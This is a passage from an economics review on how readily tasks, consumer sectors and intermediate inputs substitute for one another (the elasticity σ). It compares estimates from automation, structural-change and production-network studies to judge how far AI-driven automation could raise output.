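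At least one paper reaches a very different estimate. *Automation, Human Task Innovation, and Labor Share* (Baek and Jeong, 2023) models robots separately from other capital and estimates elasticities from regressions. A revised version puts the elasticity between tasks above one, using changes in labor's share of income across countries and an index of new human tasks built by matching patent text to task descriptions. Humlum's Danish estimate deserves more weight because it uses wages and employment, which are closer to what σ measures, but the disagreement shows how much the results depend on the method.

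### What the computer share implies

Computing became much cheaper after 2000, yet its share of US private business income fell from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If computers had kept doing the same tasks, the size of this fall would give an estimate of σ. The ratio of computers' income to all other income changes in proportion to the relative price of computing raised to the power 1 − σ, and that ratio fell by 31 percent. σ would be about 0.84 if the relative price fell by a factor of ten, and about 0.92 if it fell by a factor of a hundred.

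These values are below one but far above 0.3. At σ = 0.3, a tenfold price fall would have cut the share to 0.9 percent. For the share to be 3.0 percent instead, the tasks that computers do must have become about 3.5 times as important in production. That is possible, given how much work moved onto computers after 2000. The fall in the share is therefore good evidence that σ is below one, but it supports 0.3 only if computers took on a great many new tasks.

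Falling markups, meaning smaller gaps between prices and costs, could in principle produce the same pattern. If computer makers accept lower margins, buyers face lower prices and the inference still holds. Lower markups among the firms that use computers are a bigger problem. Most firms own their computers, so statisticians have to estimate what the machines earn, using a rate of return that can include profits from markups. But computers lose value so quickly that this return is a small part of their yearly cost. If, for example, the return is 10 percent of a computer's price and the yearly loss of value is 40 percent, halving the return would lower the estimated income by a tenth, taking the share from 4.3 to about 3.9 percent. Also, most of the debate about US markups since 2000 has been about how much they rose.

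Cloud computing creates a different measurement problem. When a retailer rents computing power instead of buying servers, the national accounts treat the fee as a current expense, so computing seems to earn less in retail. The same fee counts as income for the cloud provider. Bontadini and colleagues find that the two errors roughly cancel across the whole economy, which Jones and Tonetti's series covers. If cloud providers earn unusually high profits, the total is too high, and the computer share may have fallen even more than the series shows.

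Missing cloud payments are a more serious problem for estimates from individual industries. Bontadini and colleagues find an elasticity of 0.82 between information technology and all other inputs, and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. They exclude the information industry, where software substitution may follow a different pattern, so their sample consists of industries that mostly buy cloud services. According to their analysis, leaving out cloud payments lowers such estimates, so the true elasticities could be closer to one.

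The return on recent investment in AI equipment may well reverse the trend. Jones and Tonetti's data on computer income are too old to reflect much of the AI boom. Bontadini and colleagues report that the share of US income going to software, including research on software and AI, has risen sharply since 2017. Most of the rise occurred in the industries that produce software, with only a modest increase elsewhere. They also estimate that worldwide sales of AI chips were about $180 billion in 2025.

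A higher share wouldn't show that σ is above one, because the share would also rise if AI took on new tasks. A better test would be to track what firms spend on AI for a fixed set of tasks. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price of AI services, adjusted for capability, fell by 38.5 percent a year between March 2023 and March 2026, with an error range of 14 to 56 percent. At that rate, a firm's AI spending on those tasks should fall by about 29 percent a year if σ is 0.3, stay level if σ is 1, and rise by about 63 percent a year if σ is 2.

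### The shift to remote work

The highest estimates of substitution come from the pandemic. In a 2025 newsletter for Epoch AI, a research organization, Matthew Barnett treats remote and in-person work as the two inputs to a CES function and asks what would happen if AI could do all remote work. Barnett had GPT-4o classify the tasks in a US occupational database and found that people could do 34 percent of them remotely.

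About a third of US workers moved to remote work in 2020, while GDP fell by only 9.2 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett argues that GDP would have fallen much more if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. Fitting the model to data since 2008 gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 12.9, but Barnett advises readers not to take this figure too seriously and instead uses scenarios of 0.5 and 10. With 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers, and half of the displaced people moving to in-person tasks, GDP roughly doubles when σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold when σ is 10.

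The pandemic data can't support the high scenario. The work that moved online was the easiest to do from home, so its success is weak evidence about nursing, construction or other work that stayed in person. Government spending also supported incomes and output during the same months. As Barnett acknowledges, GDP may not have captured losses in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

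More fundamentally, the pandemic mostly changed where people did their tasks, not which tasks they did. A teacher who moves a class online is still teaching. In the earlier example, this is substitution between visiting a client and calling one, not between meetings and contracts. The σ that matters for AI measures how well a huge supply of online work could make up for too few nurses or builders, and the pandemic didn't test that.

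Barnett considers a similar explanation, that GDP held up because people could already do most tasks remotely, and argues that it makes no difference because AI could then replace more work. But it considerably changes the size of the gain. If 60 percent of work could be remote, σ were 0.3, and half of the displaced workers moved, unlimited remote work would raise GDP by a factor of about 2.6, which is still very large but far less than tenfold.

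Barnett also uses substitution between skilled and unskilled workers as a proxy for substitution between tasks. A meta-analysis of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most lay between 1 and 3, and that correcting for publication bias suggested a value closer to 4. Employers can give some skilled workers' tasks to unskilled workers and vice versa, so this elasticity can be far above σ for tasks. Barnett's low scenario of 0.5 comes from models of how consumers substitute between food and other goods, not from estimates of substitution between tasks. Humlum's estimate is slightly below 0.5, although Barnett calls that value a pessimistic lower bound.

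### Comparing the estimates

Several of these estimates of σ are too high by an unknown amount because they include the movement of tasks between machines and people, or between groups of workers, and none provides a lower bound. The evidence therefore favors a σ below one, and probably no higher than about 0.5 for broad kinds of work, but it can't rule out a value close to zero for narrow tasks.

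| Source | Value | What varied | Level of aggregation | Time horizon | Bound on σ across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | 0.3 | Capital and labor | Many studies | Mixed | Above, if substitution is easier within tasks |
| Oberfield and Raval | 0.5–0.7 | Capital and labor | US manufacturing | Long run | Above, on the same condition |
| Young | 0.4–0.5 | Capital and labor | US industries | Changes over time | Above, on the same condition |
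| Bontadini and colleagues | 0.54 | Prices of capital and labor | Nine industries in twelve countries | Averages over about a decade | Above, on the same condition |
| Jones and Tonetti, growth accounting | Below about 0.75 | Assumed σ, given the automation rate | US private business | 1950–2023 | Above, if the automation rate is right |
| Humlum | 0.49 | Wages of three groups of workers | Danish firms | Year to year | Above, if tasks move between groups; otherwise a direct estimate for broad tasks |
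| Baek and Jeong, revised version | Above 1 | Robots, other capital and new human tasks | Countries | Changes over time | Neither; a model-based estimate |
| Computer income share | About 0.84 if prices fell tenfold | Price of computing | US private business | About 25 years | Above |
| Epoch AI, pandemic | 12.9 | Number of people working remotely | US economy | Since 2008, mainly 2020 | Neither; mostly substitution within tasks |
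| Epoch AI, skill proxy | About 4 | Skilled and unskilled labor | Many studies | Mixed | Above, but very loosely |
| Epoch AI, food proxy | 0.5 | Food and other goods | Consumers | Not specified | Neither; a different elasticity |

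## Estimates of substitution across consumption sectors

Unlike most tasks, consumer goods and services such as groceries, clothes and haircuts have prices. Statisticians have recorded these prices and the quantities people buy for more than a century, so economists can estimate how readily consumers substitute between broad sectors of the economy.

In the United States, food for use at home fell from 41 percent of private consumption spending in 1900 to 7 percent in 2014, as Alder, Boppart and Müller show in *A Theory of Structural Change That Can Fit the Data*. The share spent on manufactured goods rose from 24 to 39 percent by 1950 and then fell to 26 percent. The share spent on services rose slowly from 34 to 39 percent by 1950, then quickly to 67 percent. Britain, Canada and Australia followed the same pattern, which economists call structural transformation.

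Services also became more expensive relative to manufactured goods, mostly after 1950, just as their share of spending began to rise quickly. We would expect this if σ is below one. But people also became far richer over the same period, and rich people spend differently from poor people.

### How prices move spending

Suppose that productivity grows by 3 percent a year in manufacturing and by 1 percent in services. If both sectors are competitive and use similar inputs, the price of services rises by 2 percent a year relative to manufactured goods. With CES preferences, the ratio of spending on two sectors is

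Spending on i / spending on j = (ωᵢ/ωⱼ) × (pᵢ/pⱼ)^(1−σ)

where the p terms are prices and the ω terms are fixed weights. At σ = 0.3, spending on services relative to goods grows by 1.4 percent a year and doubles in about 50 years. Workers follow the spending.

In *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth*, Ngai and Pissarides (2007) build this mechanism into a growth model. In their model, workers who produce consumption goods gradually move to the sector with the slowest productivity growth, until almost all of them work there. The economy as a whole can still grow at a steady rate during this shift.

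The mechanism also predicts that people buy relatively less from the sector that becomes more expensive. In the example, the quantity of services falls by 0.6 percent a year relative to goods.

### Why leaving out income biases σ

Consumption has often shifted away from goods that became relatively cheaper. In the United States, for example, both the price of food and the quantity bought have fallen relative to services since 1950. Alder and colleagues point out that price changes alone can't explain this, because even if food and services were perfect complements, their relative quantities would stay constant.

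The rival explanation is that as people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their money on necessities such as food and a larger share on luxuries, which include many services, even if prices don't change. US household surveys from 2014 to 2017 support this. Richer households spent a smaller share on food and a larger share on services than poorer ones, though both faced broadly the same prices.

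Ignoring income makes estimates of σ too low when the sector that becomes more expensive is a luxury, and too high when it is a necessity. Between 1950 and 2014, US spending on food roughly halved relative to spending on manufactured goods, although food became relatively more expensive. If income were ignored, this would suggest that food and manufactured goods are substitutes, with σ above one. The same calculation for food and services would give a σ below zero, which is impossible.

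### Two definitions of a sector

The estimate also depends on what counts as a sector. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013), in *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, illustrate this with a cotton shirt. Measured by final expenditure, the whole price counts as spending on manufacturing. Measured by value added, which is what each sector contributes beyond the inputs it buys, the price is split among agriculture (the raw cotton), manufacturing (the processing) and services (the shop).

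The paper estimates preferences under both definitions, using US data from 1947 to 2010. The utility function is

u = [Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × (cᵢ + c̄ᵢ)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where cᵢ is consumption from sector i. The constants c̄ᵢ bring in income. A negative constant for food acts like a minimum that people must eat before they spend on anything else. A positive constant for services acts like services that people already have without paying, such as their own cooking and childcare. When these constants aren't zero, σ is only approximately the elasticity of substitution.

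When consumption is measured as final expenditure, the estimated σ is 0.85, and a value of exactly one fits the data almost as well. Income effects dominate, since the model still reproduces most of the shift in spending when prices stay at their 1947 levels and only incomes grow. When only prices change, the model predicts that spending shares move in the opposite direction from what happened.

To measure value added, Herrendorf and colleagues first moved the cost of transport, wholesaling and retailing from goods to services. These costs made up about 45 percent of the price of supermarket food. They then used input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, to trace the rest of each purchase back to the sectors that produced it.

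With these data, the estimated σ is 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero, because the price of services rose substantially relative to manufacturing while relative quantities hardly changed. Prices matter much more under this definition, though they still can't explain the whole shift without changes in income.

### How one economy can produce both values

A σ of zero is consistent with people switching between the things they buy, because those things can each require both goods and services. Herrendorf and colleagues give the example of going to the movies or to a sports event. People readily substitute one for the other, but both require buildings and performers' time, just as a bakery's bread and cake both require mixing and baking. Switching from movies to sports events therefore doesn't replace goods with services.

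Measured substitution between agriculture and services depends on whether consumption is classified by final expenditure or by value added. Under final expenditure, groceries count as agriculture and restaurant meals as services, so a family that eats out more often substitutes services for agriculture. Under value added, the farm's contribution to both kinds of meal counts as agriculture, so much of the substitution disappears.

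Suppose that every dollar spent on any final product pays for 40 cents of value added in the goods sector and 60 cents in the services sector. If a household moves $100 from one product to another, demand for each sector's value added does not change. The value-added data would therefore not show whether final products are close substitutes, or whether they are luxuries or necessities.

This result holds exactly if each final product combines the sectors' contributions in fixed proportions and those proportions are the same for all products. The US economy nearly meets the first condition, since the estimated elasticity between sectors' contributions is 0.19 for final food and about 0.001 for final manufactured goods and services. It doesn't meet the second, because services have a weight of 0.62 in producing food and manufactured goods but 0.90 in producing final services. Input-output links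 therefore explain much of the gap between 0.85 and 0.002, but not necessarily all of it.

A growth model whose sectors are industries requires a substitution estimate based on value-added data, while one whose sectors are categories of consumer spending requires an estimate based on final expenditure data. Herrendorf and colleagues warn against using values from one kind of model in the other.

The value of 0.002 is also less certain than its standard error of 0.001 suggests, because it comes from a few smooth trends in one country and the standard error doesn't cover doubts about the form of the utility function. Official statistics make almost no correction for improvements in the quality of services, so the true price of services may be lower, and the quantity higher, than measured. Adjusting for quality raised the final-expenditure estimate only from 0.85 to 0.90, but the data didn't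 allow the same check for value added.

### Evidence from households and from 39 countries

In the utility function above, income effects fade as people get richer, because the constants become small compared with what people consume. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, use a function in which they persist, called non-homothetic CES. ("Non-homothetic" means that spending shares depend on income.) It implies

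log(spending on i / spending on j) = (1−σ) log(pᵢ/pⱼ) + (1−σ)(εᵢ−εⱼ) log C + constant

Here C is real consumption, and ε is higher for luxuries when σ is below one. Prices and income appear in separate terms, so the equation can account for their effects separately.

Comin and colleagues first apply this equation to about 61,000 observations of US household spending from 1999 to 2010. Because recorded spending can contain errors and local prices can reflect local tastes, they predict spending from annual income, and local prices from prices in other regions. Their estimates of σ range from 0.20 to 0.33. When an average household increases its total spending by 10 percent, it buys about 4 percent more food, 8 percent more manufactured goods and 12 percent more services.

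A similar survey from India has no reliable price data, so it can't be used to estimate σ, but it can be used to check the income effects. Indian households spent 52 percent of their budgets on food, compared with 12 percent in the US sample, but the relative sizes of the income effects were almost the same in both countries. This supports the assumption that income effects persist as people get richer.

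Comin and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.57 for 39 countries since the Second World War, using the number of workers in each sector instead of spending. The estimate is 0.25 for OECD members and 0.63 for the other countries, or 0.35 and 0.48 after controlling for trade. Using a different sector as the point of comparison lowers the 39-country estimate to as little as 0.33. All of these estimates are below one, but they vary too much to determine σ more precisely.

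In the model of Comin and colleagues, income accounts for 98 percent of the predicted shift of workers between agriculture and manufacturing within countries, and for at least 73 percent of the shift between manufacturing and services. Timo Boppart had earlier found that income and prices mattered about equally in the United States. He used preferences in which the response to prices changes as the economy grows, and Comin and colleagues find that this makes prices look more important. The exact share attributed to income therefore depends on the model.

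The contribution of prices depends on both σ and how much relative prices changed. If relative prices changed little, they will explain little of the past shifts between sectors, even if goods and services are strong complements. A large role for income therefore doesn't imply that σ is close to one.

### How robust is the gap between the definitions?

Using US household data, Comin and colleagues estimate σ at 0.20 to 0.33 for final expenditure and roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for value added, even though input-output links suggest that it should be lower for value added.

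Alder and colleagues also find strong complementarity in final expenditure. Their estimates pooling all four countries put the elasticities between pairs of US sectors between 0 and 0.5. They fitted US final spending from 1900 to 2014 using a slightly more general version of the utility function with constants, and estimated σ at 0.13, not 0.85. The high value for final expenditure therefore seems to depend on the period and on how the model treats income, as well as on how sectors are defined.

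### Substitution within services

Services now make up about four fifths of US value added, so substitution among them may matter more than substitution between services and goods. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, divide 37 service industries into two groups by their past productivity growth. From 1947 to 2019, productivity grew by an average of 2.35 percent a year in "progressive" services, such as telecommunications, air transport and retail, and by 0.33 percent in "stagnant" services, such as hospitals, education, restaurants and legal services.

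The elasticity of substitution (σ) estimated from value added is 0.269 between goods and services but 1.029 between stagnant and progressive services. The difference comes largely from the period after 1970. Until then, both the price of stagnant services and spending on them rose relative to progressive services. After 1970, their relative price rose faster, but relative spending leveled off. If the two groups were complements, the faster rise in price should have made relative spending rise faster too.

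A value of 1.029 is so close to one that a model with σ fixed at one fits almost as well. Estimates from US household data also put σ above one within services, and below one between goods and services.

With σ above one, consumers eventually shift away from services whose productivity barely grows, so these services can't come to make up the whole economy in the long run. Duernecker and colleagues calculate that shifts between industries lowered annual US productivity growth (TFP) by 0.24 percentage points from 1949 to 2019. In their simulations, labor productivity growth slows by only about another 0.1 points between 2019–2039 and 2069–2089. This implies a mild cost disease, unless AI or something else changes productivity trends. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) also expect the effect to diminish rapidly in the United States, but not in Europe, where certain stagnant services have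 expanded greatly.

Differences among services also affect estimates that treat them as a single sector. As noted above, the simple price mechanism can't explain why people buy relatively more services as services become more expensive. Sen (2024), in *Structural Change at a Disaggregated Level*, finds that in the postwar United States this pattern largely reflects the mix of different services within the sector. A single σ for goods and services may therefore give little information about any particular service.

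| Source | Data | How sectors are measured | σ | Role of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herrendorf and colleagues | US, 1947–2010 | Final expenditure | 0.85 | Dominant |
| Herrendorf and colleagues | US, 1947–2010 | Value added | 0.002 | Smaller, but still needed |
| Comin and colleagues | US households, 1999–2010 | Final expenditure | 0.20–0.33 | Strong |
| Comin and colleagues | US households, 1999–2010 | Value added | About 0.3–0.5 | Strong |
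| Comin and colleagues | Indian households, 2007–2012 | Final expenditure | No estimate | Similar to the US |
| Comin and colleagues | 39 countries, postwar | Employment | 0.57 (0.25–0.63 in subsamples) | At least 73% of the predicted shift |
| Alder and colleagues | US, 1900–2014, pooled with three other countries | Final expenditure | 0–0.5 | Needed to fit the data |
| Duernecker and colleagues | US, 1947–2019, goods and services | Value added | 0.269 | Services are luxuries |
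| Duernecker and colleagues | US, 1947–2019, two groups of services | Value added | 1.029 | Stagnant services are luxuries |

### What consumer choices can show about automation

These estimates apply most directly to automation that makes some sectors much cheaper than others. Suppose a sector with a fifth of all spending becomes infinitely productive while the output of the others stays the same. The gain in total output then depends heavily on which published estimate is used. Ignoring income effects, the ceiling formula gives a gain of less than 0.1 percent at σ = 0.002, about 9 percent at 0.269, about 34 percent at 0.57 and more than 200 percent at 0.85.

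If AI lowers costs by similar proportions in factories, hospitals and law firms, sectors' relative prices barely change, and substitution between them hardly matters. Any limit on output must then come from tasks within each sector.

Consumer data can't measure substitution between the tasks that go into producing a good or service. Suppose surgery becomes more expensive, and families respond by buying fewer clothes. This shows how they choose between health care and clothing, but not whether a hospital can make up for a shortage of nurses with more scans. Several consumer estimates happen to be near 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for tasks, but they don't confirm that value.

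The two kinds of substitution interact. A shortage of nurses limits the economy less if people are willing to buy other things instead of hospital care. The estimates suggest that people substitute to some extent among services, but much less between services and goods. A weak link inside one service industry may therefore limit the economy less than a weak link common to nearly all of them.

Income effects also make the decline of agriculture weak evidence that σ is below one. Agriculture's share of the economy shrank as it became vastly more productive, as would happen with σ below one. But Comin and colleagues find that income explains nearly all of that shift. If they are right, food would have lost much of its share even if σ had been one, in which case weak links would impose no ceiling.

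The estimates come from modest changes in relative productivity. At the growth rates that Duernecker and colleagues report, productivity in goods rose only about 1.8-fold relative to services between 1947 and 2019, far less than the change AI might bring.

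## Complementary inputs in production networks

Firms sell much of their output to other firms. A bakery, for example, buys flour, electricity, accounting software and delivery services. Economists call these purchases intermediate goods. They make up about half of gross output, the total value of what firms produce, and the rest is GDP. When one industry becomes less productive, its customers' costs rise, and then their customers' costs. A weak link can therefore limit industries that never deal with it directly.

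### The multiplier from intermediate goods

In a 2011 paper on economic development, Jones describes how a poor electricity supply can reinforce itself. It makes banking and construction more expensive, so new dams become harder to finance and build, which holds back the electricity supply further.

The simplest version of the model has a single good that people can consume, invest or use as an input:

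Q = A × (K^α × L^(1−α))^(1−m) × X^m

Suppose intermediate goods' share of gross output, m, is one half, and productivity rises by 1 percent. Output first rises by 1 percent, which gives firms 1 percent more intermediate goods. Those goods raise output by another 0.5 percent, the resulting increase in intermediate goods adds 0.25 percent, and so on. Output rises by 2 percent in total, so the multiplier is 2, which equals 1/(1−m).

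Some of the extra output also becomes machines, which raise output again. If α is one third, capital accumulation alone has a multiplier of 1/(1−α), or 1.5, and capital and intermediate goods together have a multiplier of 3. Doubling A then raises GDP per worker by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8, without intermediate goods and by a factor of 2³, or 8, with them. Suppose differences in investment and similar factors already make one country four times as rich as another. A twofold gap in productivity widens the ratio to 11.3 without intermediate goods and to 32 with them. At the end of the twentieth century, the income ratio between countries at the 95th and 5th percentiles was a little over 32.

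Part of this result could be a matter of measurement. Economists often estimate productivity from GDP instead of gross output, which makes a twofold gap in A appear fourfold. The multiplier would then restate the gap without explaining it. Jones responds by starting from a distortion of known size. Suppose thieves or corrupt officials take 10 percent of every firm's output, and households eventually get it back, so nothing leaves the economy. Firms respond by buying too few inputs and machines. Jones's formula implies that GDP per worker falls by about 5 percent without intermediate goods and 11 percent with them, because the thieves take a share of the flour as well as a share of the bread made from it.

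This answers the objection, but the losses are small compared with the income gaps between countries. Even if thieves took half of all output, the country would be only 2.7 times poorer, whereas income per person in the United States was more than 50 times that in Ethiopia or Tanzania. Explaining larger gaps requires other differences between countries, or distortions that hit some industries harder than others. These uneven distortions do more damage when inputs are complements.

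### Complementary inputs and misplaced workers

Jones's full model has many goods, each of which can serve as a final product or as an input. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is below one among inputs and above one among final products. Banks, hospitals and chip designers can hardly work without computer services, but someone looking for entertainment can play a computer game, watch television or ride a bike.

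An extreme case shows how much the allocation of workers and machines matters. Suppose a country produces ten goods that are perfect complements as inputs and perfect substitutes for consumers, and that intermediate goods make up half of gross output. Productivity is 1 in nine industries and 0.1 in the tenth, such as transport. If the country divides its workers and machines evenly, the tenth industry limits the supply of inputs, and total factor productivity (TFP) is 91 percent lower than if all ten industries had a productivity of 1. If the country moves workers and machines to where they are worth most, the tenth industry gets more than half of the resources used to make inputs, and TFP is only 47 percent lower.

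Two countries with the same technology can therefore differ almost sixfold in TFP because only one strengthens its weak link. Regulation, theft or bad roads could each stop workers and machines from moving to where they are needed. The same mechanism appeared in the automation results, where output depended heavily on whether displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks.

The gap is smaller with less extreme elasticities. Jones notes that complementarity often has smaller effects than expected because producers and consumers can work around a weak link. An earlier version of the paper, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, stated that the model could easily generate 50-fold income differences. The published version claims only that these forces bring economists closer to understanding large differences. This more cautious claim fits the calculations better because the degree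 of complementarity, unlike the multiplier, is hard to measure.

### Hulten's theorem

Jones's multiplier applies when productivity changes everywhere. For a change in one industry, economists usually start from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978:

Change in log Y = λ × change in log A

An industry's Domar weight is its sales divided by GDP, and it equals the percentage by which GDP rises when the industry's productivity improves by 1 percent. If an industry's sales equal 4 percent of GDP, a 1 percent improvement in its productivity raises GDP by 0.04 percent.

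The theorem uses an industry's sales, not just its value added, because higher productivity also reduces the purchased inputs it needs. A bakery that becomes 1 percent more productive needs about 1 percent less flour, oven time and labor for each loaf. Sales count many goods more than once, so the λs of all industries add up to more than 1. When intermediate goods make up half of gross output, the λs add up to 2. A 1 percent productivity improvement in every industry then raises GDP by 2 percent, which is Jones's multiplier before counting any new machines.

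Under Hulten's theorem, the shape of the network doesn't matter for small changes in an efficient economy. The price of electricity, for example, already reflects what one more unit is worth to every direct and indirect user, so tracing those users is unnecessary. The theorem doesn't hold in an economy with distortions like the theft in Jones's model.

### Why losses are larger than gains

Walmart and US electricity production each have sales of roughly 4 percent of GDP. The theorem gives them equal importance, yet a large failure of the power supply would surely do more damage than a large failure at Walmart. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, explain the difference by adding a second term:

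Change in log Y ≈ λa + ½ × (dλ/da) × a²

Here a is the change in log A, and dλ/da measures how the industry's sales share responds to its productivity. In the simplest case, industries use only labor, sell directly to consumers, and can hire workers away from one another. Then

dλ/da = (σ−1) × λ × (1−λ)

If workers can't change industries, σ−1 becomes 1−1/σ. For complements (σ below one), both expressions are negative, but 1−1/σ is further from zero. Because a² is positive whether productivity rises or falls, the second term makes losses larger and gains smaller. When an industry's productivity falls, buyers spend more on its output despite getting less of it, so its share grows and each further loss counts for more. A rise in productivity shrinks the share, so each further gain counts for less.

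For an industry with λ of 4 percent, σ of 0.5 and mobile workers, the first term is a loss of 2.8 percent if productivity halves and a gain of 2.8 percent if it doubles. The second term is a loss of 0.5 percent in both cases. The table shows exact results for this industry, including for much larger changes in productivity.

| Productivity of the industry | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0, workers move | σ = 0, workers stay |
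|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a tenth | −8.8% | −15.3% | −26.5% | −90% |
| Halves | −2.7% | −3.2% | −3.8% | −50% |
| Doubles | +2.8% | +2.4% | +2.0% | 0% |
| Rises tenfold | +9.6% | +5.7% | +3.7% | 0% |
| Rises a thousandfold | +32% | +8.2% | +4.2% | 0% |

At σ = 1, the industry's sales share never changes, so Hulten's theorem is exact for changes of any size. At σ = 0, halving the industry's productivity reduces GDP by 3.8 percent if workers can move into it and by 50 percent if they can't. Baqaee and Farhi point out that fixed proportions alone don't produce large departures from the theorem. Mobility can matter as much as σ, since an economy with σ = 0.5 and immobile workers has the same results as one with σ = 0 and mobile workers.

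When labor and intermediate goods are complements (σ below one), Jones's multiplier is still a reliable guide to small productivity changes, but it exaggerates large gains and understates large losses. Suppose a unit of gross output initially requires half a unit of intermediate goods, which firms combine with labor in fixed proportions. If productivity doubles throughout the economy, the same labor and inputs produce two units. Replacing the half unit used up leaves 1.5 units, compared with 0.5 before, so GDP triples. With σ equal to one, it would quadruple. If productivity halves, the economy produces only as much as it uses up, so GDP falls to zero. With σ equal to one, it would fall to a quarter of its initial level.

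### When one input becomes very cheap

The same arithmetic applies to an input that AI makes much cheaper. In the σ = 0.5 column, a tenfold improvement lowers the industry's sales share from 4 percent to 1.3 percent. A further 1 percent improvement raises GDP by 0.013 percent, about a third of its original effect. For a thousandfold improvement, multiplying the original share by the full change in productivity gives a predicted gain of 32 percent, but the true gain is about 8 percent.

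Baqaee and Farhi's formula, however, is an approximation that fits well when productivity doubles but works badly for changes this large. For a thousandfold improvement, it implies that GDP would fall by about 17 percent, which makes no sense because firms could ignore the better technology. The ceiling formulas derived for automated tasks are appropriate for such cases, and they put the limit at 8.5 percent if workers move and 4.2 percent if they don't.

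The effect of an input's price also depends on which industries buy the input. In one of Baqaee and Farhi's examples, firms combine labor with energy, and consumers choose among the firms' products. Suppose energy sales are 4 percent of GDP, σ is 0.5 between energy and labor, and consumers have an elasticity of 2 between products. If every industry uses energy equally, dλ/da is −0.019. The consumers' elasticity makes no difference in this case, because cheaper energy lowers all prices in the same proportion. If only one industry in ten uses energy, dλ/da is 0.002. Cheaper energy then lowers the prices of only some products, consumers shift toward them, and the gain slightly exceeds what Hulten's theorem predicts.

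AI services are more like energy, which every industry buys, than like software for designing drugs, which only a few industries use. Switching between products would therefore add little to the gain from cheaper AI. Consumers have more room to switch when only a few industries use the input that gets cheaper.

### Oil shocks and long-run growth

Baqaee and Farhi apply their correction to the oil crises of the 1970s by averaging oil's sales share before and after the shock. Crude oil sales rose from 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979, and world production fell about 13 percent below its trend between 1973 and 1980. With the original share, the estimated loss is 1.8 percent of 13 percent, or 0.23 percent of world output. With the average share of 4.7 percent, it is 0.61 percent, or 2.6 times as much.

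This method doesn't require knowing σ, because the change in the share already reflects it. If the shortfall alone caused the rise in oil's share, the figures imply that σ between oil and everything else was about 0.08. That value is probably too low, since buyers who feared further cuts may have pushed up the price by stocking up. The share was back at its earlier level by 1986, after Saudi Arabia had flooded the market with cheap oil.

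The correction also matters for slow changes that add up over decades. US TFP grew by 68 percent between 1948 and 2014. If every industry had kept its 1948 sales share, the same improvements would have raised TFP by 87 percent. The difference is about 0.3 percentage points a year, close to the 0.24 points that Duernecker and colleagues found with a different method. The difference is an upper estimate of how much complementarity slowed growth, because it also includes the effect of richer households buying more from slow-growing industries.

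### The 2011 earthquake

Sudden shortages offer a more direct way to measure substitution between inputs. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami in northeastern Japan destroyed factories, closed ports and cut off electricity for months. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015) studied the effect on firms in the United States. Japanese-owned firms there were especially exposed because imports from Japan made up about 22 percent of their input costs, compared with 1 percent for other firms.

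US customs records show each firm's imports month by month. There were no similar records of output, so the study used each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in. Compared with those of other multinationals, the Japanese-owned firms' imported inputs and output both fell by about half at the lowest point. Separate production data for car plants support this measure. Output at Japanese-owned plants was nearly 60 percent below trend in May and recovered by September.

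An equal fall in imports and output suggests that σ was close to zero. Imported inputs made up about 35 percent of these firms' costs, so if σ had been one, halving imports alone would have lowered output by only about 22 percent. This inference assumes that firms kept their other inputs. If they had also dismissed half their workers, output would have halved at any value of σ, but Boehm and colleagues find that employment changed little.

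The study also estimates σ directly for 550 firms by comparing how they combined inputs in the six months before and the six months after the earthquake. The estimated σ between Japanese materials and all other materials was 0.20 for Japanese-owned firms, 0.62 for other multinationals and 0.42 for firms that operated only in the United States. The estimated σ between materials as a whole and the combination of capital and labor was 0.03 to 0.04 in all three groups.

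The low estimates for Japanese-owned firms are plausible because 86 percent of their imported inputs came from within the same company. Such parts often fit only that company's products, and no other supplier makes them. But the estimates near zero are uncertain. For firms without foreign operations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second elasticity runs from 0.03 to 1.68. Giving larger firms more weight raises the estimate for Japanese-owned firms from 0.03 to 0.24. Both values imply strong complementarity, but they would have different effects in a growth model.

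### Other disasters and other networks

One earthquake could be a special case, but *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) covers 41 US disasters between 1978 and 2013, including hurricanes, floods and blizzards. Each did more than $1 billion in damage and lasted less than 30 days. Barrot and Sauvagnat identified suppliers and their customers from company reports, which must name any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of sales.

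When a disaster struck a supplier, the customer's sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. The study excluded customers headquartered within 300 miles of the supplier, so the same disaster was unlikely to strike both. It found no effect on firms that had bought from the supplier only in other years, which suggests that missing deliveries caused the decline.

Customers lost sales only when the supplier made specific inputs, meaning that it sold specialized goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents. Customers could replace ordinary inputs quickly. When they couldn't replace a specific one, they also bought less from their other suppliers, as expected if inputs are complements. For every $1 of sales that suppliers lost, customers lost $2.40. The combined $3.40 counts some production twice, because a customer's sales include the cost of its inputs, so it doesn't measure the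 fall in GDP. Barrot and Sauvagnat don't estimate σ, but their results match a model in which inputs from different suppliers are strong complements.

*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed picture of a network, tracing the effects of the 2011 earthquake through records of about half of all Japanese firms. In the following year, sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points at firms whose suppliers were in the disaster area and by 3.1 points at firms whose customers were there. One step further away, it fell by 2.8 points at customers of the disaster-area firms' customers and by 2.1 points at suppliers of their suppliers.

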